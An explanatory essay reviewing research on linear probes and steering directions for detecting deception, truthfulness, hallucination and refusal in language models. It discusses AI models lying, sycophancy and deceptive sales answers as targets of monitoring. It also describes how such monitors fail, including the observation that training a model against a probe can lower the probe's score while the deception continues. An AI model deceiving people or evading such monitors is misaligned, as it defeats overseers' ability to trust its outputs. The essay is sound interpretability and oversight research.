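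Unlike aliasing, this does not require the two properties to have identical labels. The proof holds even if all four combinations are equally common.

If the nuisance is correlated with the property, α can be far above 1 without lowering the AUROC much. When α is above 1, the score s₂ misorders a pair only if the positive lacks the nuisance and the negative has it. Suppose that 90% of positives have the nuisance and 90% of negatives lack it. The score s₂ then misorders only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99, even if s₂ gives the nuisance ten times as much weight as the property. If half of each group had the nuisance, the AUROC of the same score would be 0.75.

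### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein measured how strongly real probes respond to a nuisance by editing texts to change the nuisance but not the probed property. The main experiments covered four combinations.

| Texts | Probed property | Nuisance | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | A person rewrites what the review says about the food |
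| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swaps pronouns, first names and gendered nouns |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | "Doesn't work" becomes "fails" |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" |

For each combination, Klein trained 70 kinds of linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B and another 70 on Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer and the fitting method. In the correlated training data, the nuisance went with the property in 90% of texts. In the decorrelated data, it did so in 50%. The measure of sensitivity is

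sensitivity = (average change in score when the edit flips the nuisance) / (average score of positives − average score of negatives)

A positive value means the score moved in the direction the training correlation suggests. For example, if reviews that praise the service score 4 points higher on average than reviews that criticise it, and rewriting the food comments from critical to positive adds 2 points, the sensitivity is 0.5.

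The table shows the range of sensitivities after correlated training. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts and nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon reviews, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
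| Amazon reviews, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some of the best service probes, changing only the comments on the food moved the score most of the way to the other class. On biographies, equally accurate Qwen probes differed more than fourfold in their sensitivity to the wrong property. Picking the most accurate probe does not reliably reduce this sensitivity, because its rank correlation with AUROC ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 depending on the setting.

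Convergent evidence did not identify the better probes either. When an edit reversed the opinion of the service, all the top restaurant probes' scores moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes. But the same probes' sensitivity to food, which they should have ignored, ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

Decorrelated training removed most of the systematic effect. The average shift was within 0.08 of zero on biographies and Amazon reviews, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen on restaurant reviews. But an average near zero can hide individual shifts in opposite directions. Ignoring direction, food edits still moved the typical Qwen probe's score by 0.25 of the gap, while replacing neutral words with synonyms moved it by 0.06. (The synonym edits were smaller, so this comparison is rough.)

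A probe can become sensitive to a nuisance that has no natural link to the property if the training data links them. In the original Amazon reviews, first-person words are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), whereas negation is about twice as common in negative ones. If the sensitivity came from these natural associations, it should have been greater for negation. After correlated training, however, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Some of this difference may come from the edits, since replacing "not good" with "bad" can make an opinion stronger.

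If a researcher can label the nuisance but cannot make reliable edits, an easier test is to measure AUROC only on examples where the property and the nuisance disagree. When Klein chose Qwen biography probes by this measure instead of overall AUROC, sensitivity to gender fell from 0.22 to 0.13, while overall AUROC fell by only 0.001. Sensitivity fell to 0.03 when the candidates also included probes trained after the gender direction was removed from the activations. A high AUROC on these examples is not enough by itself, because a score that only detected the absence of the nuisance would also be perfect on them.

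Another experiment tested probes for toxic comments. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on data with the same correlation as in training, but they usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

These experiments concern opinions, occupations and toxicity, not deception. A reader can judge the first three largely from the text. Klein also used two language models to filter the edits, and only 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews passed. It is therefore an open question how strongly deception probes respond to falsehood, but the same kind of test could measure this.

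### A four-cell test for deception

When someone uses a truthfulness probe to look for deception, deception is the property of interest and falsehood is the nuisance. Testing the probe requires statements of all four kinds: deceptive and false, deceptive and true, honest and false, and honest and true. Suppose a model is selling a used car that has been in a crash, and the prompt includes the car's history. A customer asks whether the car has ever had an accident.

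| | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | Sincere truth: the history lists the crash, and the model says so | Misleading truth: the history lists the crash, and the model says only that the car passed its last inspection |
| **False answer** | Honest mistake: the history omits the crash, and the model says there was none | Lie: the history lists the crash, and the model says there was none |

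Lies differ from sincere truths in being both false and deceptive, so a test set with only these two cases cannot show which property a probe detects. Honest mistakes (false but not deceptive) and misleading truths (deceptive but not false) separate the two properties. Honest mistakes also help distinguish a probe for what is false from a probe for what the model represents as false. If high scores mean "false" or "deceptive", the expected scores are as follows.

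| What the probe detects | Sincere truth | Honest mistake | Lie | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Low | High | High | Low |
| What the model represents as false | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Deception | Low | Low | High | High |

Here are invented scores from two probes on three answers of each kind.

| Kind of answer | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere truth | −2.0, −1.4, −0.6 | −1.9, −1.2, −0.7 |
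| Honest mistake | 0.8, 1.3, 2.1 | −1.0, −0.2, 1.0 |
| Lie | 0.9, 1.7, 2.2 | 0.9, 1.5, 2.4 |
| Misleading truth | −1.6, −0.9, −0.3 | −0.8, 0.6, 1.1 |

Each comparison between a deceptive cell and a non-deceptive one involves nine pairs. When probe A compares lies with honest mistakes, the lie scored 0.9 ranks above one honest mistake, the lie scored 1.7 ranks above two, and the lie scored 2.2 ranks above all three. Six of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. The other comparisons work the same way.

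| Comparison (deceptive cell first) | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and sincere truths | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lies and honest mistakes | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misleading truths and sincere truths | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misleading truths and honest mistakes | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| All deceptive and all non-deceptive answers | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The probes perform equally well on a benchmark of lies and sincere truths. The second and third rows hold truth value fixed, so they show how well each probe detects deception itself. In the fourth row, probe A ranks every pair backwards because it responds mainly to falsehood.

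Comparing average scores gives a similar result. Probe A scores false answers 2.63 higher than true ones on average, but deceptive answers just 0.30 higher than non-deceptive ones. For probe B, the differences are 1.25 for falsehood and 1.62 for deception. So even probe B, with its overall AUROC of 0.86, responds to falsehood about three-quarters as strongly as to deception.

Real answers for the four cells are harder to obtain than Klein's edited reviews. Editing a sentence can change whether it is true, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents and why it answered. In the car example, a researcher could edit the history instead of the answer. The model's "No" is an honest mistake if the history omits the crash, and may be a lie if the history lists it. The model should also give the answers itself, because a model that reads someone else's lie may not be deceiving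 anyone.

If every deceptive answer follows a prompt that rewards a sale and no other answer does, a probe can succeed by detecting the reward. The non-deceptive cells therefore need cases in which the model has the same incentive but answers honestly. The honest mistakes should include both confident errors and guesses, with separate results for each, because a probe that responds to uncertainty would flag only the guesses.

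Someone also has to decide which true answers are misleading, and these judgments may be no more valid than the probe. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about psychiatrists' ratings of a patient's rigidity. A test's developer might treat such a rating as the correct answer, even though the psychiatrist may have based it on something as minor as the patient straightening a desk blotter.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Berger's, for example, has every cell except honest mistakes.

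### Statements that are neither true nor false

The four-cell test assumes that every answer is true or false. Real conversations also contain greetings, questions and claims about things absent from the model's training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) draws on earlier work to propose five criteria for a good truth probe, one of which is that it should abstain in such cases.

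| Criterion | What the probe must do |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Classify new examples from its own training domain correctly |
| Generalization | Classify examples from other domains correctly |
| Selectivity | Abstain on statements that are neither true nor false |
| Manipulation | Supply a direction that changes the model's output predictably when added to the activations |
| Locality | Change mainly the relevant words in the output, not unrelated ones |

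One study tested the selectivity of probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It combined true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings with statements containing made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." No model can have learned whether the statements with made-up names are true.

The standard binary probes could abstain through conformal prediction. This method uses held-out examples to choose which labels to return for each statement, so that the correct label is among them at least 90% of the time. If it returns both "true" and "false", or neither, the probe abstains. The probes still frequently labelled statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence.

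Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has a separate direction for each of "true", "false" and "neither", and reads every token in a statement instead of only the last. They scored probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. On statements about word meanings, a probe built from the difference between average activations scored 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, while their probe averaged 0.87. Their probe also transferred between subjects, though how well depended on which subject it was trained on and which it was tested on.

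| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The comparison with the binary probes is uneven because only the new probe was trained on "neither" statements. A simpler three-class probe that reads only the last token did about as well when tested on that token, so much of the improvement probably comes from adding the third class. The simpler probe did worse when tested on whole sentences or transferred to other subjects.

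A probe could also identify "neither" statements by detecting unfamiliar words, because every statement with this label contains invented names and the true and false statements do not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented names are stand-ins and need further validation. Disputed claims, or real events from after the model's training, would be a better test.

They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on truth without scoring high on falsehood. Someone who treats a low truth score as a sign of lying may therefore flag statements that the model has no information about.

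A probe can meet some of the criteria and fail others. For example, one binary probe's direction affected the models' output almost as strongly as the new probe's, but its classifications were much less accurate and transferred poorly. Even a probe that met all five criteria could detect deception poorly, because the criteria only test whether it measures truth, which may not be a good guide to deception.

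### Training directly on a few positive examples

If a handful of verified examples of deception were enough to train a probe, developers would have less need for substitutes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes work with 1 to 10 positive examples, and whether it helps to add hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect from a model that usually behaves well.

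They tried this on detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B, using 1,750 negative examples. They also tried it on detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally, using 340 negative examples. The table shows the average improvement across the five best probes from training with these large negative sets instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives. The recall figures use a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

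| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

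Extra negatives therefore helped most when there were the fewest positives, but the benefit did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. Using a language model to double the number of spam examples raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number with real ones. Using generated examples to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because they began to detect the style of the generated text. Larger models tended to need fewer examples, though not in every case.

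Spam is a simple concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and success at detecting it does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment. The dishonesty task is closer to the intended use, but it covers only one benchmark and one layer of one model. A probe trained on a few lies told under pressure may not detect other kinds of deception, just as the email probes gained little on text messages. A developer who has never caught a model deceiving has no positive examples, so a substitute may be the only option.

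A probe trained directly on the target property also needs discriminant evidence. Klein trained every probe directly on the property it was supposed to detect, and many still responded strongly to the nuisance. This is more likely when there are very few positive examples, because they can share irrelevant features by chance. Suppose there are 20 unrelated features, each present in half of all answers. The chance that three deceptive examples all have a given feature is 1/8, so the chance that they share at least one of the 20 is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. With ten examples, it is about 2%.

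The choice of negatives can reduce this problem. A probe is less likely to rely on a feature shared by all the positives if many of the negatives have it too. For deception, the most useful negatives would be honest mistakes, which a developer can collect in large numbers by asking the model hard questions without giving it any incentive to mislead. Adding them would weaken the correlation between falsehood and deception in the training data without requiring more examples of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions to which the model knew the answer, rather than adding honest mistakes, so their results do not show how well this would work.

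Testing such a probe is harder than training it. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure performance on a separate balanced test set because they had many spare labelled examples, but a developer with six verified lies might train on three and test on the other three. Even if the probe caught all three, its true recall could be low, since a probe that catches only 37% of lies would catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same 5% standard, a probe that caught ten out of ten could have a recall as low as 74%.

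## Whether a direction that detects a behaviour also controls it

Even a well-tested probe shows only that its score correlates with a property. If a direction in a model's activations marks deceptive answers, developers often want to push the activations the other way to get honest ones. Whether this works depends on which of three claims about the direction is true.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
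| The activations contain information about deception | Train a probe and try it on new examples |
| The model uses this information when it answers | Remove the information and see whether the answers change |
| Changing the information changes the behaviour | Add the direction to the activations and see whether the model deceives more or less |

A probe can detect a behaviour from information that the model's later layers do not use. Strongly shifting the model's activations along a direction can change its answers through a route that the model does not normally use, so a change in the answers does not show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction.

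### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when part of a model represents a property. The first, information, is that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The second, use, is that the model relies on this information to perform its task, so removing it should make the output worse. The third, misrepresentation, is that an activation can represent the property incorrectly, and that correcting it would improve the output.

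For example, suppose the early language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. This might be because it incorrectly represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Such interventions can mislead in two ways. If the activation holds several copies of the information and the researcher removes only one, the output may stay the same even though the model uses the information. The removal may also damage other information. In "The man with the children waves at us", an edit meant to remove information about whether each noun is singular might also scramble which noun goes with the verb, and the model would then get the verb wrong for a different reason. Harding therefore requires an intervention to work against every plausible probe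 for the property and to leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. Since nobody can check every probe, Harding suggests training several and treating representation as a matter of degree.

The best-known removal test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which was partly a response to evidence that probes can find linguistic properties a model's task never required. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it as four checks:

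1. The model contains the information.
2. It performs worse without it.
3. The loss is greater than after removing the same amount of random information.
4. Putting the information back restores most of the performance.

Removing information from a model's activations shows whether that information is necessary for the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, which replaces activations to test whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

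A monitor needs only Information, as long as the information concerns the property of interest and remains available where the monitor runs. An intervention needs evidence that changing the activations changes the behaviour as intended. Use is not enough for this, because a model may use information in a way that adding one direction cannot imitate. (For deception, the researcher must also say what counts as a worse output. An edit that makes a dishonest sales agent honest is a failure if the task is selling.)

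### How steering works

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation h while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αd

Steering adds αd to the activation at layers and tokens the researcher chooses, with a strength α that can be negative to push in the opposite direction. If a later part of the model takes the dot product of that activation with weights r, steering changes the result by α(r·d). The effect depends on how much d overlaps with the weights that later layers apply, while a probe's success depends on how well its own weights separate the two groups of examples.

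Detecting a behaviour and controlling it can require different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, (p + n, n), where p is 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, and n is the formality of the conversation, which is unrelated to deception. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the formality and recovers p exactly. But adding (1, −1) to an honest activation also lowers the second entry, so the later layers receive the wrong formality. The difference between the average deceptive and average honest activation is (1, 0). Adding this turns an honest activation into exactly the deceptive one for the same conversation, but it makes a worse probe because its score, p + n, varies with formality. Logistic regression tends to find directions like (1, −1), so its probe can be better than the difference in averages at detecting deception but worse at controlling it.

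### Truth directions

Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes transferred well between types of truth but poorly to sycophantic lying, also tested what their directions do to a model's answers. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same kind, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering at layer 15 changed the quantity

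log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

Domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the correct answer's share of their combined probability would move from 50% to about 51% with a domain-specific direction, or to about 48% with the general one.

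They attribute this result to the test being factual. Most of the domain-specific directions came from similar data, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. A test on sycophantic answers might therefore have given a different ranking. They also suggest that perhaps only the specific directions affect the output.

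Even the helpful directions mostly reinforced answers the model already preferred. They raised the difference by about 0.10 on the questions where the model was most confident in the correct answer and had little effect where it favoured the wrong one.

### Detecting hallucinations without correcting them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct models' wrong answers. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions each. For each model, they built a direction from the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They then added or subtracted this direction at one layer, just before the answer began, at three strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model, strength and sign corrected a single wrong answer.

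Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with hallucination, or that steering at a single layer may be the wrong kind of intervention. A third possibility is that steering could not have fixed many of the errors, because it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly. Getting the model to admit ignorance would have been more achievable, but the correction rate counts only correct answers.

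It is also a little odd that the steering corrected none of the about 180 questions Qwen2.5-7B got wrong. If it had changed many answers, we might expect a few to become correct by luck. The steering may have barely affected the answers, in which case we can learn little about the direction from this result.

The probes were not especially good detectors either. Roy and colleagues compared them with output confidence, a measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

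| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe on the five larger models, even though the probe figures are the best of five token positions. Unlike confidence, the probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, but its AUROC on Qwen at that point was only 0.630. Confidence would probably be less useful against deception, since a model can produce a lie with high confidence.

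### Recognising an invented subject and declining to answer

When asked for the capital of Norlandia, which does not exist, Gemma-2-2B usually makes one up. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a probe could separate 50 questions about invented subjects from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model decline to answer less often and make up answers more often.

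They compared this direction with one for declining to answer. A model scores each possible next word using a list of output weights for that word. To get the refusal direction, they averaged the weights of words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.06, so they were nearly perpendicular.

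A second detection direction, also built from output weights, had a similarity of 0.12 with the declining direction, and similarities of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this small positive value as a stable feature of language models, but it may come from their word lists. Both directions add the weights of "I" and subtract those of "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the weights of different words were unrelated and equally long, these shared words alone would give

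(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 · √0.5) ≈ 0.11

The directions are still far from aligned, but the consistency across models is less informative than it looks.

Removing the second detection direction from the activations left the model's next-word prediction almost unchanged. By Harding's test, this suggests that the model does not use the information about whether a subject exists. But Galeone and colleagues also found that their two detection directions were nearly at right angles, so plenty of that information probably survived the removal.

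The angle between two chosen directions cannot show whether what a model detects affects its output. In Llama-3.2-1B, the detection and declining directions had a similarity of only 0.20, yet the model declined every question about invented subjects and answered those about real ones. Some signal about whether the subject is real must therefore reach its output, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge.

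Sometimes one direction both detects a behaviour and controls it. Gemma normally puts formatting marks around structured data, even when nobody wants them. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the marks from those for an opening brace. The resulting direction detected which format the model was about to use, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did so. However, this direction is close to the output and directly favours one next token over another, and deception has no comparable token.

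### Steering deception

The clearest evidence that steering can change deception comes from Luikham's experiments on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in which probes transferred unevenly between spontaneous and instructed deception. Luikham took directions from the last token of the prompt and added them at layers 19 to 32. A language model then scored the answers for deception from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores on prompts that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

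| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Away from deception, instructed direction | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Away from deception, spontaneous direction | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Towards deception, instructed direction | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Towards deception, spontaneous direction | 45.9 | 87.8 |

Because spontaneous fabrication was rare, Luikham also separately analysed the scenarios where it had occurred. Steering away from deception made 96.55% of these answers honest with the instructed direction (matching 28 of 29 cases) and 86.2% with the spontaneous one (matching 25 of 29). Random directions had the same effect 35% of the time, so omitting this comparison would have overstated the effect of the deception directions.

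The last token of the prompt was the best place to find a steering direction but one of the worst places for a probe. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception there had an AUROC of 0.604. This may be because averaging over many examples can reveal a shift that is too small to classify any single example. Successful steering does not guarantee that the same activations would support a good monitor.

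In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for three properties on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows which method gave the best direction for detection and which gave the best for steering when tested on data unlike the training data.

| Property | Best detector | AUROC | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
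| Deception | Logistic regression | 0.722 | Difference of averages |
| High-stakes conversation | Logistic regression | 0.774 | Difference of averages |
| Sycophancy | Difference of averages, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

The first two rows fit the formality example. The reversal for sycophancy may be due to the choice of candidates, because Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the best sycophancy detector. Steering and detection also worked best at different layers. For high-stakes conversations, these were layers 6 to 10 for steering and layer 20 for detection.

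The ranking for steering comes from a test of the model's judgment. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model's activations on a transcript that lacked the property and asked the model whether the property was present. They scored the shift in its judgment so that 0 means no change and 1 means the full difference between transcripts without and with the property. They also steered the model while it wrote its own replies, and another language model rated those replies from 1 to 10.

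These measures often disagreed. With the difference of averages at full strength, the model's judgment of high-stakes conversations shifted by 1.34, but the rating of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one setting raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, but it shifted the model's judgment the wrong way, by −0.92, and made the replies much less coherent. A developer using only the judgment test would have rejected the setting that changed behaviour most, and might have expected the high-stakes direction to have a large effect on behaviour.

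The results do not show whether these directions could make a deceptive model honest, because every steered example started without the property. In one deception test, the unsteered replies were already rated 6.7 on average, which left little room for an increase. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings.

### When harmfulness and refusal come apart

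Even successful steering may not show which property a direction represents. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made models refuse it.

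To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The two properties also differed without steering. At the last token of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it accepted resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in another model, GPT-OSS.

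### When a correlate is a good alarm

Whether a direction controls a behaviour may not matter to someone who only wants to monitor that behaviour. A thermometer shows how warm a room is, even though heating the thermometer does not warm the room. Similarly, a probe may detect a by-product of deception that has no effect on the model's answers. If the by-product appears whenever the model deceives and not otherwise, the probe is an excellent monitor.

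This reply is right, and failed steering is therefore not a reason to discard a monitor. But it assumes that the correlation will last. Suppose a probe perfectly detects whether a conversation gives the model an incentive to make a sale, and a developer uses it to look for deception. If t is the share of deceptive answers with the incentive and f is the share of honest answers with it, then

AUROC = ½(1 + t − f)

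| Setting | t | f | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set with many kinds of conversation | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Deployment as a sales agent | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| After training that stops most deception in sales | 10% | 50% | 0.30 |

The probe measures the incentive perfectly in every row. In the second row it is useless for detecting deception because every conversation has the incentive, and in the third it is misleading because most of the remaining deception happens in conversations without the incentive.

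In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a fragile correlation between a direction's score and a model's behaviour, though not for a safety property. They trained a direction on Gemma 3 4B to distinguish gains and losses that exist only on paper from those already settled. Across their prompts, bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the score. After they controlled for prompt features such as topic and amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Steering along the direction did not change the median bet at any strength they tried. The score could help predict bets in that collection of prompts, but there is little reason to trust it in another.

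A probe can still work after the model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that had been trained further. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A rotation has little effect on detection if it mostly adds differences that the probe ignores.

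The probes did worse on new prompts. Tsatsos had trained them on pairs such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and how to kill a person, so that they could not identify harmful requests by alarming words alone. But on another benchmark, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they evidently still responded partly to how a request sounds.

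Causal evidence can give some reason to expect the correlation between a probe's signal and deception to last. If a model cannot deceive without the information the probe detects, the signal must be present whenever the model deceives, in any setting. Removing that information and testing whether the model still deceives can support the claim that the model needs it, but only for the kinds of deception tested, and later training may give the model another way to deceive.

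The correlation between a probe's score and the behaviour is most at risk when developers train a model to lower that score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, even though a newly trained probe can still detect the property. Developers who train on the score therefore need a separate measure of the behaviour.
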